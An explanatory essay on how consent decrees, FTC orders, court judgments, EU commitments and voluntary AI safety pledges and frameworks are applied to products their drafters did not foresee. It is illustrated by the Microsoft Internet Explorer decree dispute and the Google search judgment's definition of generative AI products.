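# How technology companies' commitments are applied to later AI products

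## The kinds of commitment and what gives each its force

Technology companies sign some commitments to end a lawsuit or an investigation. Judges impose others after a trial, and companies make still others unprompted, including promises about how they will test and release AI systems. Many of these commitments last for years, during which the companies release products that the drafters did not anticipate, and someone has to decide whether the commitments cover them.

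In 2014 Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, settled charges that it had deceived users about whether their messages disappeared. The charges came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. That year's final order barred Snapchat from misrepresenting how well it protected users' information and required it to run a privacy program under outside monitoring for 20 years. In 2023 Snap added an AI chatbot called My AI. In January 2025 the FTC sent the Department of Justice a complaint about the chatbot's alleged risks to young users. The investigation grew out of a review of Snap's compliance with the 2014 settlement, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025). The FTC kept the complaint confidential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging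 its chatbot harms young users* (2025), so its announcement does not make clear whether it accused Snap of violating the 2014 order or only the general law.

### Commitments that a court or an agency enforces

A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment. *Explaining consent decree* (Rijo, 2026) goes clause by clause through a typical one, which ended a children's privacy case against Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok. The government filed its lawsuit in February 2019 with a 17-page agreed order attached, and the judge entered the order a month later. The company had to pay $5.7 million, delete data from the accounts of children under 13 and keep compliance records for ten years. The order also bound the company's "successors and assigns", which matters when an app changes owners. Such wording is part of a commitment's scope clause, which specifies the companies,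 products, models or conduct that the commitment covers.

A consent decree gets its force from the company's agreement and the judge's signature. In *Local Number 93, International Association of Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court called the voluntary nature of a decree "its most fundamental characteristic." Once the judge has signed, a breach is contempt of court. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust decree required the company's officers and directors to certify every year that they understood this. It also gave the government plaintiffs "exclusive responsibility" for enforcement, so a rival that thought Microsoft was breaking the decree could complain but could not enforce it.

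Antitrust decrees that the Justice Department negotiates also go through public review. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, as Rijo explains, the department must publish the proposed text at least 60 days before it takes effect and answer public comments. The judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest, and usually defers to the government.

For a company, an FTC order resembles a consent decree, except that no judge signs it. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), the Commission can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company may settle without admitting liability, but it then gives up its right to have a court review the order. After 30 days of public comment, the Commission decides whether to make the order final.

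A company that breaks an FTC order faces civil penalties, not contempt. The government has to sue in a federal district court, which sets a penalty for each violation. The Commission must refer such cases to the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025). The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had interrupted the price data used to calculate the yearly increase, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. One such penalty is small for a large company, but violations add up, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2020 for violating its 2012 order.

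FTC orders usually last 20 years. Before 1995 they had no end date. That year the Commission adopted a policy of ending its administrative orders automatically after 20 years unless the government had gone to court to enforce them (Federal Register, 1995). The policy does not cover orders that the FTC obtains from federal judges, which count as consent decrees when the company agrees to them. The lawyer Villafranco (2026) points out in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* that these court orders are perpetual by default, although the parties can choose a term. For example, a May 2026 order involving the location data company Kochava runs for ten years.

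The 20-year default may not last. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he had ordered a review of it, because "the order length should fit the crime and the risk of recurrence." Villafranco argues for ten years, partly to avoid locking companies into outdated compliance routines. But rapid change can also be a reason for longer orders, since a ten-year order over Snapchat would have expired in 2024, a year after My AI appeared. The Commission was still issuing 20-year orders in August 2026.

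A court imposes a litigated judgment without the company's consent. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) against Google followed two trials, one on whether the company had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, and one on remedies. Both sides proposed texts, and Judge Amit Mehta went through them provision by provision, "adopting, rejecting, or modifying" each, according to his opinion on the Department of Justice website. Violating the judgment is contempt of court, as with a consent decree. But a company that never consented has good reason to appeal, and Google did. PPC Land describes the judgment as running for six years.

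In the European Union, a company under competition investigation can offer commitments, and Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the European Commission make them binding by decision. The Commission then closes the case without finding that the company broke the law. If the company later breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover without having to prove the original suspicion. In 2013, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for releasing an updated version of Windows 7 without the screen it had promised to show European users, which offered a choice of web browsers.

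### Promises that companies make on their own

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no court or agency has ordered. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made one on AI safety at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen made another around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Neither text has a penalty clause. The main sanction is embarrassment, but legal action is also possible. US law forbids deceptive practices, which the FTC defines as material claims, omissions or practices likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Snapchat voluntarily assured users that messages disappeared, and the FTC treated that assurance as deceptive. An AI safety pledge would probably be a harder case, because the agency would have to show that the promise mattered to the people who bought or used the product.

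The Seoul signatories promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. If tests show, for instance, that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must put certain safeguards in place before it goes further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both work roughly this way. The company writes the framework, runs or commissions the tests, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can publish a new version when it likes.

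Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Each company still decides most of what its framework contains, but the state's attorney general can now seek penalties if the company doesn't follow it.

| Instrument | Who writes the text | Who enforces it | Penalty for a breach | How long it lasts | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
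| Consent decree | The parties; a judge approves it | The government plaintiff, through the court | Contempt of court | The term in the decree, often ten years in antitrust cases | The judge, usually at a party's request |
| FTC order | FTC and company; the commissioners vote on it | The government, by suing in federal court | Up to $53,088 per violation, plus injunctions | Usually 20 years | The FTC, at the company's request or on its own initiative |
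| Litigated judgment | The judge, after hearing both sides | The plaintiffs, through the court | Contempt of court | The term the judge sets (six years for Google search) | The judge, or a higher court on appeal |
| European competition commitment | The company; the European Commission accepts it | The European Commission | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Usually a fixed term in the decision | The European Commission, for example after a material change in the facts |
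| Voluntary pledge | Companies, often with a government | Nobody directly; the FTC if the promise deceived consumers | None in the text | Open-ended; the White House pledge was to last until similar regulation took effect | The companies |
| Safety framework | The company | The company | None in law | Until the company replaces it | The company |
| Safety framework under SB 53 | The company, on topics the statute lists | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | As long as the statute applies to the company | The company, which must publish material changes with its reasons |

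### Interpretation, amendment and cancellation

When a product arrives that the drafters of a commitment did not foresee, the people in charge of the commitment can interpret, amend or cancel it. One clause of Microsoft's 2002 decree allowed all three. Any party could ask the court for orders to "carry out or construe" the decree, or to "modify or terminate any of its provisions", as quoted in a later Department of Justice court filing, *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*.

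Interpretation means deciding what the existing words require in the new case. For consent decrees, the starting point is *United States v. Armour & Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court ruling that confines judges to the "four corners" of the document. The Court reasoned that a decree records a compromise, so a judge who reads it in light of one side's purposes gives that side something it failed to win in the negotiation. If the old words cover a new product, they have covered it since its launch, and the company may already be in breach.

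When a commitment is amended, the new duty ordinarily starts only from the amendment. How hard it is to amend a commitment depends on the instrument. In 1932 the Supreme Court required "a clear showing of grievous wrong" before a judge could alter a decree. In 1992 it relaxed the test for decrees that reform public institutions, which a judge can now alter if there has been a significant change in fact or law and the proposed remedy fits that change. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests to reopen* (2024), a company that wants the FTC to alter an order must file sworn statements of specific facts showing that changed conditions of law or fact, or the public interest, require the alteration. The Commission must decide within 120 days. An AI developer can alter its own safety framework by editing the document, though in California it must publish and explain the change.

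Cancellation removes all or part of a commitment for old products as well as new ones. In 2026 X Corp., formerly Twitter, petitioned the FTC to set aside or modify its privacy order, and the FTC (2026) lists American leadership in artificial intelligence among the petition's grounds. The Justice Department sought cancellation in bulk in 2018, when it moved to terminate nearly 1,300 old antitrust judgments that it considered obsolete. Expiry has the same effect as cancellation, without any decision about the new product.

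Parties often dispute whether a reading of a commitment interprets it or amends it. A broad enough reading of old wording has the same effect as an amendment without anyone having to meet the test for one, so a company held to that reading will tend to call it rewriting. A company that reads its own framework narrowly can instead weaken its promise without visibly editing the text.

### Why the words run out

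Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties must do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, and long commitments about technology are especially incomplete. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The judgment of December 2025 repeatedly names generative AI products. For example, it bars Google from requiring device makers to distribute such a product as a condition of licensing its Play app store. If the parties had settled in 2021, the decree would very likely have covered search engines, browsers and voice assistants but not chatbots. The drafters could have used broader wording, but they could not have listed a product that did not yet exist.

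The economist Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize for work on incomplete contracts, emphasized who has the right to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. A judge decides under a decree, but under an ordinary safety framework the decision falls to the company that made the promise, which also bears the burden of a strict interpretation.

Drafters who can't predict the future can write a specific rule, which settles in advance what the company must do, or a general standard, which leaves much of that to whoever applies it later. A very specific rule in Microsoft's 2002 decree required Windows to let users and computer makers replace certain Microsoft programs with rivals' products. For each new version of Windows, the duty covered the Microsoft programs that existed seven months before the last test release. Both sides could easily check that date, but programs Microsoft finished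 later were not covered for that version, however much they mattered to competition. Specific rules can miss important things in this way, and a company that knows exactly what a rule covers can plan around it. Such rules can also outlive their purpose and keep requiring work on a product that hardly anyone uses.

Commitments written in general terms can apply to more products. The FTC's 2011 order against Google arose from Buzz, a social network that soon closed, but it barred misrepresentations about privacy in broad terms. Within a year Google had agreed to pay $22.5 million under the order over advertising cookies in Apple's Safari browser, which were unrelated to Buzz. But a company may not know what a general standard requires until a dispute is over, and a court may find the standard too vague to enforce. Federal procedure requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what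 it forbids or commands. Judge Mehta refused on that ground to include a general ban on circumvention in the Google judgment, and in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required the medical laboratory LabMD to maintain "reasonable" data security. No judge reviews a voluntary framework in this way, so a promise of "adequate" safeguards can stand for years while only the company decides what is adequate.

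## How courts read an old decree when a new product appears: Microsoft and Internet Explorer

Judges read a consent decree much like a contract when deciding whether it covers a new product. In 1997 and 1998, Microsoft and the Justice Department asked the courts to decide whether a 1995 decree covered Internet Explorer. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of one sentence in the decree, and largely about the word "integrated", which nobody had defined.

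### What a judge may look at

The rule that a judge must stay within the "four corners" of a decree comes from *United States v. Armour & Co* (1971), a case about meatpackers. In 1920 the five largest American packers, including Armour, settled an antitrust suit by accepting a decree that kept them out of the grocery trade. It barred Armour from "engaging in or carrying on" that trade and from owning an interest in any firm that did. About fifty years later the bus company Greyhound bought a majority of Armour. Greyhound also ran restaurants and workplace canteens, and the government argued that the purchase put Armour back in the food business. Justice Marshall, writing for a majority of four to three, held that the purchase did not breach the decree because no clause stopped a grocer from owning Armour. The drafters could have written a broader ban, since they bound the packers' "successors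 and assigns" in one paragraph but not in others.

Marshall granted that the government's argument about purpose would have "great force" before a court designing a remedy after a trial. But Armour had given up its right to a trial in exchange for these particular words, so it owed only what the words required. He added that the government could instead sue to block the purchase under the merger laws or ask the court to modify the decree because circumstances had changed.

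The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co.* (1975) gave judges slightly more guidance. A 1962 FTC order had barred a bread company from "acquiring" other bakeries for ten years, but the company bought some anyway. It argued that acquiring happens once, on the day of the deal, so it owed a single penalty of at most $5,000 for each purchase. The government wanted $1,000 for every day the company kept the bakeries. Five of the nine justices agreed with the government that "acquiring" included keeping the bakeries after buying them.

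The justices reasoned that a judge should read a consent order "basically as a contract" and may therefore consider the circumstances in which the parties made the deal, any technical meaning the words had for them, and documents that the order expressly incorporates. The bakery agreement said that the FTC's complaint could help interpret the order, and the complaint described a company that grew by keeping what it bought. Antitrust lawyers also used "acquiring" in the wider sense. The justices thought this approach was consistent with reading a decree within its four corners, and they repeated earlier warnings against modifying a decree under the guise of interpreting it.

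That leaves much open to dispute. A technical meaning can support one reading and the history of the negotiations another. In the Microsoft case, the trial judge relied on the technical meaning, while the appeals court relied on the negotiating history.

### Why doubt favors the company

The government usually enforces a decree by asking the judge to hold the company in contempt. To succeed, it must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the company violated a "clear and unambiguous" provision. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (1997), Judge Jackson added that he had to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the accused company, because a court order must state exactly what conduct it outlaws.

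This standard matters a lot for unforeseen products. If the drafters did not have the product in mind, their words will often bear two readings, and the company's reading only has to be plausible. This is fair to a company that guessed wrong in good faith, but it also lets a company release the product first and argue afterwards, with little risk of punishment for the interim. The Justice Department asked the court to fine Microsoft $1 million a day, and the court imposed no fine.

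Even when a company defeats a contempt petition because a clause is too unclear, the judge can still clarify the clause and order the company to follow it from then on. Microsoft disputed this, but the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (1998) ruled against it on this point. The court also noted that an order that goes beyond the decree is a modification, so the government must then meet the separate test for changing a decree.

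### The 1995 decree and its exception

The Justice Department sued Microsoft in July 1994 over the way it licensed operating systems to computer makers. The two sides had already agreed on a settlement, and the court entered it as a decree in August 1995.

Section IV(E)(i), the clause later in dispute, grew out of a 1993 complaint to the European Commission by the software company Novell. A typical personal computer then ran both MS-DOS, Microsoft's basic operating system, and Windows 3.11, which put a graphical display on top of it. Novell, which sold a competing version of DOS, complained that Microsoft's license terms gave computer makers a financial reason to take MS-DOS along with Windows. Antitrust lawyers call this tying, which means selling one product on condition that the buyer also takes another.

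Section IV(E)(i) barred Microsoft from licensing an operating system on terms "expressly or impliedly conditioned upon" the computer maker also licensing another Microsoft operating system or any "other product". A proviso in parentheses said that the clause, by itself, "shall not be construed to prohibit Microsoft from developing integrated products". Microsoft wanted the proviso because it was about to release Windows 95, which merged DOS and the graphical display into one system. The decree named Windows 95 as a single product that Microsoft could license.

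The parties came close to defining "integrated". During the negotiations, Microsoft claimed the right to keep developing integrated products "that provide technological benefits to end users". It then withdrew those words, saying it wanted to avoid "vague or subjective criteria", and assured the American and European officials that the deletion "did not represent a substantive change". The officials accepted the shorter text. Four years later, the appeals judges used the deleted phrase to help decide what "integrated" meant.

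Internet Explorer was first released with Windows 95 in July 1995, a year after the parties signed the settlement and a month before the court entered it. The parties disagreed about whether anyone had foreseen it. Microsoft pointed out that Bill Gates had announced in April 1994 that Windows 95 would include Internet software, and said it had given the government documents about its plans. The department replied with an e-mail that a Microsoft employee had written that same month. He wrote that Windows 95 would contain "all the plumbing" for going online, but that users would have to get "cool apps like Mosaic", an early browser, from other companies.

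Microsoft required computer makers to install Windows 95 as delivered, including the Internet Explorer browser. When one of the country's largest manufacturers removed the browser's icon from its machines, Microsoft gave notice that it would end the company's Windows license, and the manufacturer put the icon back. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum Of The United States In Support Of Petition For An Order* recounts this episode and explains why the department cared about a free program. Programmers could write software to run inside a browser on any operating system, and if enough did, computer buyers would need Windows less.

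In October 1997 the department learned that Microsoft planned to require computer makers to install the newest version, Internet Explorer 4.0, from February 1998. Until then Microsoft was supplying it on a separate disc, and computer makers could choose not to install it. The department filed its contempt petition on October 20.

### Two readings of one sentence

The department argued that Internet Explorer was clearly an "other product". Microsoft gave the browser its own name, advertising and license, sold it in its own box, and offered a version for Apple's Macintosh. Microsoft also tracked the browser's share of what its staff called the browser market. Three weeks before the petition, Gates said in a speech that version 4.0 would give Microsoft more than half of all browser users.

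The Justice Department argued that the proviso did not help Microsoft because it protected "developing" integrated products, and the complaint was about forcing customers to take them. In its view, Microsoft could build whatever it liked and try to sell it. Internet Explorer 4.0 was a good example. When computer makers lost the choice to leave it out in February, the contract would change, but Windows, the browser and the technical connection between them would stay the same.

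Microsoft gave "integrated" its dictionary meaning of "combined", "united" or "incorporated into", which described nearly every feature it had added to its operating systems in sixteen years. Most of those features had once been sold separately. Microsoft said it had signed the decree only because the proviso preserved its "unfettered" right to decide what went into Windows, subject to the general antitrust laws. Taken literally, this reading had no limit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief Of Petitioner United States Of America*, Microsoft had said before the petition that it could require computer makers to put "orange juice" or "a ham sandwich" in the box. At the December hearing, its lawyer conceded that Microsoft could not simply declare Word and Excel to be part of Windows, but Jackson could not see how Microsoft's reading distinguished those programs from the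 browser.

### The district court's order and the quarrel over it

On December 11, 1997, Jackson refused to find Microsoft in contempt because its reading of the decree was plausible, but he doubted that it was correct. He reasoned that an antitrust decree dealing with tying probably used "other product" as tying law did. The leading tying case, *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), involved a hospital that made surgical patients use its chosen anesthesiologists. The Supreme Court had held that surgery and anesthesia were separate products, however closely the two worked together, because patients saw them as separate and wanted to choose their anesthesiologist. Customers wanted to choose their browsers too. Jackson thought the department would probably win, and that Microsoft's reading would leave the clause "essentially meaningless".

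He therefore issued a preliminary injunction, which nobody had requested in that form. Until the case ended, Microsoft could not require computer makers to take any current or future Microsoft browser as a condition of licensing Windows 95 "or any successor version". He appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master to take evidence and propose findings by the end of May.

Microsoft (1997) appealed within days, arguing that once Jackson had rejected contempt "the case should have ended there". To comply with the injunction in the meantime, it offered two options to computer makers who did not want the browser. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (1997), one was a version of Windows 95 that Microsoft itself believed would not work, and the other was a version two and a half years out of date. Jackson had written of not forcing computer makers to accept the browser's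 "software code", and Microsoft maintained that Windows 95 could not run without that code. Six days after the original order, the department asked again for Microsoft to be held in contempt, arguing that the company was violating both the "letter and spirit" of the injunction by choosing a reading that made no sense and then blaming the judge for it.

The two sides settled this second dispute in a stipulation, which the department's case file, *U.S. v. Microsoft Corporation [Contempt]*, dates to January 22, 1998. Microsoft would comply if it let computer makers run the Windows uninstall utility on Internet Explorer 3, or remove the icon and hide the program file. The underlying code stayed in place. So an order that Jackson had written for this one product, with both parties in front of him, needed a negotiated interpretation within six weeks. Computer makers may have had little interest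 in these options. Microsoft's lawyer later suggested to the appeals court that none had used them, though he had no evidence of this in the record.

### The appeals court's test for integration

The appeals court reversed Jackson on June 23, 1998, partly on procedural grounds. Jackson had not warned Microsoft that he was considering a preliminary injunction, so the company could not argue whether waiting would harm anyone. He had also wrongly referred the central question of interpretation to a special master. These errors were enough to decide the appeal, but the court also interpreted the clause so that the parties would not keep litigating on a mistaken reading.

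Judge Williams, writing for himself and one colleague, began with two points that the parties had certainly agreed on and that any correct reading of the clause had to respect. The clause had to forbid tying MS-DOS to Windows 3.11, the practice Novell had complained of, and it had to allow Windows 95, because the decree named it.

Both sides' readings failed this standard. The department identified a product by what it did, so the browsing function in Windows 95 counted as the same product as the browser sold in stores. But Windows 95 also contained the functions of MS-DOS and Windows 3.11, which Microsoft had sold separately, so the department's reading would have outlawed Windows 95 itself. Microsoft's reading treated two discs in one box as an integrated product as long as Microsoft did not license the second disc separately to computer makers, so that reading would have given Novell nothing.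 Williams also noted that both readings made the outcome depend on Microsoft's marketing. Under either, Microsoft could improve its legal position by no longer offering a program separately, which would not help competition and might harm it.

Williams's own definition was that an integrated product joins functions so that the result has "advantages unavailable" to a buyer who gets them separately and combines them. This sets two requirements. Buyers must be unable to make the combination themselves, which rules out the two discs in a box. The combination must also have some technical value, so a manufacturer that merely "bolted" two products together would fail. Williams gave the example of a Windows 95 "artificially rigged to crash" if someone deleted the browser's main file.

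On the evidence then before the court, Windows 95 with Internet Explorer passed the court's test. Other programs could use the browsing functions without opening a separate browser. Internet Explorer 4.0 also improved parts of Windows unrelated to the web. For instance, it let users rearrange the Start menu, and it used the component that displayed web pages to show small previews of files on the hard drive.

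It was harder to say whether Microsoft or the computer makers had combined the two products, because the makers received version 4.0 on its own disc and installed it themselves. Williams thought the separate disc didn't settle the question, since a single program can come on three discs. In his view, Microsoft had combined the products by designing code that served both, which no computer maker could do. Apart from the code that Windows also used, Internet Explorer consisted of four lines of programming that called up the browser, and he compared those lines to a key. He concluded that section IV(E)(i) probably allowed the package, subject to a fuller record.

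### Deference to designers

Williams wanted courts applying the test to an integrated design to ask only whether there was "a plausible claim that it brings some advantage", not whether the design was better overall. He reasoned that courts have limited competence to judge high-technology products, and that a judge who wrongly forbids a design may deprive everyone of an improvement. He also thought this approach fitted the bargain, because Microsoft had negotiated for the freedom to design products that customers would like.

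Judge Wald agreed that the injunction had to be lifted but objected to nearly everything in this part of the opinion. She called the majority's version of the proviso "too safe a harbor with too easily navigable an entrance". On her reading of the test, if Microsoft made a mouse with a modestly useful patented feature and wrote Windows to work best with it, the two would be integrated and Microsoft could make every computer maker buy the mouse. Williams replied that Microsoft would have to show that the pair worked better when Microsoft combined them than when a computer maker did, which would be difficult for a mouse.

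Wald's more troubling point was that a software manufacturer controls how separate two products are. It can mix their code until neither runs properly alone. Windows 95 would not start without Internet Explorer's code, and the majority treated this as evidence of integration. Wald thought it proved very little, since Microsoft had written the code. She argued that Microsoft, with its "privileged knowledge of the inner workings of its operating system", could find some technical advantage in absorbing almost any program, including word processors and spreadsheets.

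Wald proposed weighing the benefits of combining two products against the evidence that people wanted them separately. The calculator built into Windows 95 would pass easily, because hardly anyone wanted to buy a calculator program. Microsoft would need much stronger reasons to include a browser. Wald offered this as one possible reading of the clause, and wanted the district court to hear evidence on what the parties had meant before anyone chose a reading. She noted that Lessig, during his short time as special master, had suggested another, that the clause prohibited tying by contract but not by engineering.

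The four main readings sort the same three products differently:

| Reading | MS-DOS packaged with Windows 3.11 | Windows 95 | Windows 95 with Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Forbidden | Forbidden, on the majority's analysis, if Microsoft still sold MS-DOS separately | Forbidden |
| Microsoft | Allowed, if Microsoft did not license MS-DOS separately to computer makers | Allowed | Allowed |
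| Majority (Williams) | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Wald | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on evidence about demand and benefits |

The majority had a fair answer to Wald's balancing test. The sentence in the decree does not mention balancing, and it is hard to see how a judge would weigh a better Start menu against the existence of a browser market. Sales figures might help, but they do not exist on the day a product comes out. There was also no sign that the parties had applied such a test to Windows 95, which had itself merged two large markets.

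Wald's objection about mixed code seems harder to answer. The majority said that a sham would still fail, but a court that defers to any plausible benefit will rarely be able to detect one. Williams had criticized both sides for making the decree's coverage depend on how Microsoft marketed its products, but his own test made it depend on how Microsoft designed them. A company under such a clause can change its obligations by redesigning the product after it signs. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers often combine programs for good reasons, and each combination takes something else outside the clause.

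The court could have reached a different result despite its doubts about judging software design. The department was challenging a license condition, and its distinction between building a product and forcing customers to take it would have spared judges most of the engineering questions. But everyone in the case, including the department, accepted that the right to "develop" integrated products covered more than research and development. Wald also read the proviso as a right to develop and license them. If the drafters had written "developing but not requiring", Microsoft would have had a much weaker case, though it might also have refused to sign.

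### A new lawsuit instead

In May 1998, before the ruling, the department and a group of states had sued Microsoft again, this time directly under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Both sides agreed that the 1995 decree did not prevent the new suit. Williams remarked that the department might now find the decree case "unpromising". The new suit was the first of the two routes that Marshall described in *Armour*, and the department did not ask to modify the decree.

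In the new suit, the proviso no longer limited the government, which could challenge much more than one license condition. But the government now had to prove that Microsoft had monopoly power and had abused it, whereas a company accused of breaking a decree has already accepted the obligation. When Microsoft appealed again in 2000, it argued that the 1998 ruling's test for integration should have decided the tying claim in its favor and that Jackson, again the trial judge, had refused to follow it.

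Jackson issued his findings of fact in 1999 and ordered Microsoft's breakup on June 7, 2000. In 2001 the full appeals court threw out the breakup but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. The court counted the mixing of browser code into Windows among the illegal acts, although the same design feature had helped Microsoft under the earlier decree in 1998. A 2002 decree replaced the breakup as the remedy, and its drafters defined "middleware" to cover browsers and similar programs.

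The attempt to use the 1995 decree took eight months, from October 1997 to June 1998, and produced an injunction that lasted about six months. The first judgment in the new case came two years and eight months after the contempt petition, and the 2002 decree came about five years after it. Part of that time went on issues much wider than the browser, so the undefined word was not the only cause of the delay. Meanwhile, AOL bought Netscape, the main competitor, during the second case, and by the end of 2002 nearly all web users used Internet Explorer.

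## Writing a definition that reaches later products: the Google search judgment

In the Google search case, the unforeseen product was generative AI, and it arrived before the judge had written the remedy. The federal government and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion for such placements in 2021, and about half of all US searches went through those defaults. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. Mehta (2025) noted in *United States v. Google LLC* that no witness at the liability trial had testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing made it a central issue.

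Mehta chose the remedies in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, dated September 2. He settled the wording in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on December 5, the day he entered the judgment.

Two parts of the judgment cover AI. The first restricts the contracts through which Google distributes its products, including its AI products. For example, Google may not require a phone maker to install its Gemini chatbot in order to get Google Maps. The second requires Google to share some search data with qualified rivals, which can include AI companies, and to supply them with search results and ads. The definition of a "GenAI Product" therefore affects both which contracts Google may make and which companies can receive its data, results and ads.

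### Why a search remedy could cover AI

Google objected that AI products were outside the two markets it had monopolized and had played no part in the finding against it. Mehta replied that a court may also forbid acts "of the same type or class" as the illegal ones, a rule from the 1969 Supreme Court case *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine*. Google had conceded that this rule allowed limits on how it distributed the Gemini app and its voice assistant. The harder question was whether AI companies should receive Google's data and search results.

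For that, Mehta relied on what the products do. He found that chatbots and search engines could both "fulfill a broad array of informational needs", although chatbots also write code and draw pictures, and search engines are still better at taking people to a particular website. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Asked who could compete with Google to be Safari's default, Cue said of the existing search engines, "I don't think the incumbents can do it", but he thought companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity might.

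Mehta had earlier rejected the plaintiffs' similar claim that Google's contracts held back related technologies such as Branch's, which searched inside phone apps. Branch's chief executive and documents described its product as distinct from web search, so Mehta saw no sign that it could replace Google. By contrast, the evidence "overwhelmingly" indicated that chatbots could.

The judge's main precedent was a 2002 judgment against Microsoft. Several states had refused to join the federal government's settlement in the Windows case, and the court held a separate hearing on the remedies they wanted. Microsoft had acted illegally against middleware, such as the Netscape browser and the Java programming technology, which threatened Windows because other programs could run on middleware instead of on Windows. By 2002, software running on servers and networks posed a similar threat, but the liability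 ruling had not dealt with it.

The 2002 court asked whether the newer technology could function much as the older middleware did, and whether it had a reasonable chance of weakening Microsoft's hold on the market. Server and network software met both conditions, so the court ordered Microsoft to disclose technical information that would help such software work with Windows. An appeals court upheld that provision in 2004 but warned that judges have less freedom when writing forward-looking provisions, because these may stop a company from finding new ways to serve customers.

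The same court refused to cover everything the states wanted. The states had offered extensive testimony about web services and handheld devices and proposed a very broad definition of middleware. The court found that most software under that definition had shown no potential to become a platform like Netscape or Java. Google's *Brief in Support of Entry of Its Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) relied on this refusal and argued that only some uses of generative AI had been shown to threaten search.

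Both sides could therefore cite the 2002 ruling, which supported covering a new technology that does the same job as the old one, but going no further. Mehta's definition follows the ruling on both points.

### Three definitions of a "GenAI Product"

The parties agreed that generative AI meant AI that creates new content, such as text, images or code. They disagreed about which products containing it the judgment should cover.

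| Proposal | What form the product may take | What the product must do |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | Any application, service, feature or tool | Nothing in particular, as long as it "involves or makes use of" generative AI |
| Google | Several separately defined products, which for Google's own products meant mainly mobile apps | Have answering general questions "among its principal functions" |
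| Court | Any application, service, feature or tool that uses generative AI | Have answering general questions "among its principal functions" |

Here, "answering general questions" means that the product answers "information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics" and draws on a broad range of public information to do so.

Google pointed out that it had put generative AI into all its significant products. The technology drafted emails in Gmail, summarized documents in Drive and helped people find old pictures in Photos. The plaintiffs had offered no evidence about competition among email or photo apps. While the two sides were exchanging documents, the plaintiffs' lawyer had told the court, "If it doesn't relate to Search, we're not interested in that." At a hearing in October 2025, the plaintiffs said they had not intended to cover these functions, but Mehta answered that their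 text "unequivocally" did.

The judge thought Google's terms were too narrow because they might cover only Gemini and Google Assistant among Google's products, or only mobile apps. He therefore combined the plaintiffs' long list of forms with Google's requirement about function. This was sensible because Google could easily have moved a chatbot from an app to a browser or a pair of glasses, but it would be harder to stop the chatbot from answering questions without making it less useful.

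The judgment also blocks some simpler ways to avoid it. It names the Gemini app only as an example and covers its "functionally equivalent successors", so renaming the app would not exempt it. It states that "including" never limits a term to the examples that follow. The definition of "Google" extends to any company in the Alphabet group that controls or oversees the relevant products. Mehta was thinking of DeepMind, the Alphabet subsidiary that helps develop Google's AI.

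Google also tried to get lighter rules for the AI products the judgment covered. Its draft would have barred it from requiring phone makers to take Search or Chrome to get any other Google app. For Gemini, the ban would have covered only deals for Search, Chrome and the Play store, so Google could still have licensed Maps only to phone makers that also installed Gemini. Mehta called this a "semantic head fake". Google argued that it had no market power in chatbots, but he replied that a remedy need not be limited to products the company already dominates. The final rules for AI products match those for search.

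### Applying the definitions to six products

The table shows the differences for particular products. "Stated" means that Mehta gave the result or that it follows directly from his reasons. "Inferred" means that the result comes only from applying the wording.

| Product | Plaintiffs' definition | Google's terms | Court's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Covered (stated) | Covered (stated) | Covered (stated) |
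| AI answers in Google Search | Covered (inferred) | Probably not covered (inferred) | Probably covered (inferred) |
| Email drafting in Gmail | Covered (stated) | Not covered (inferred) | Not covered (stated) |
| Waymo's driverless cars | Covered if they use generative AI (inferred) | Not covered (inferred) | Not covered (inferred) |
| An agent that writes software | Covered (inferred) | Not covered (inferred) | Probably not covered (inferred) |
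| An agent that shops for the user | Covered (inferred) | Probably not covered (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |

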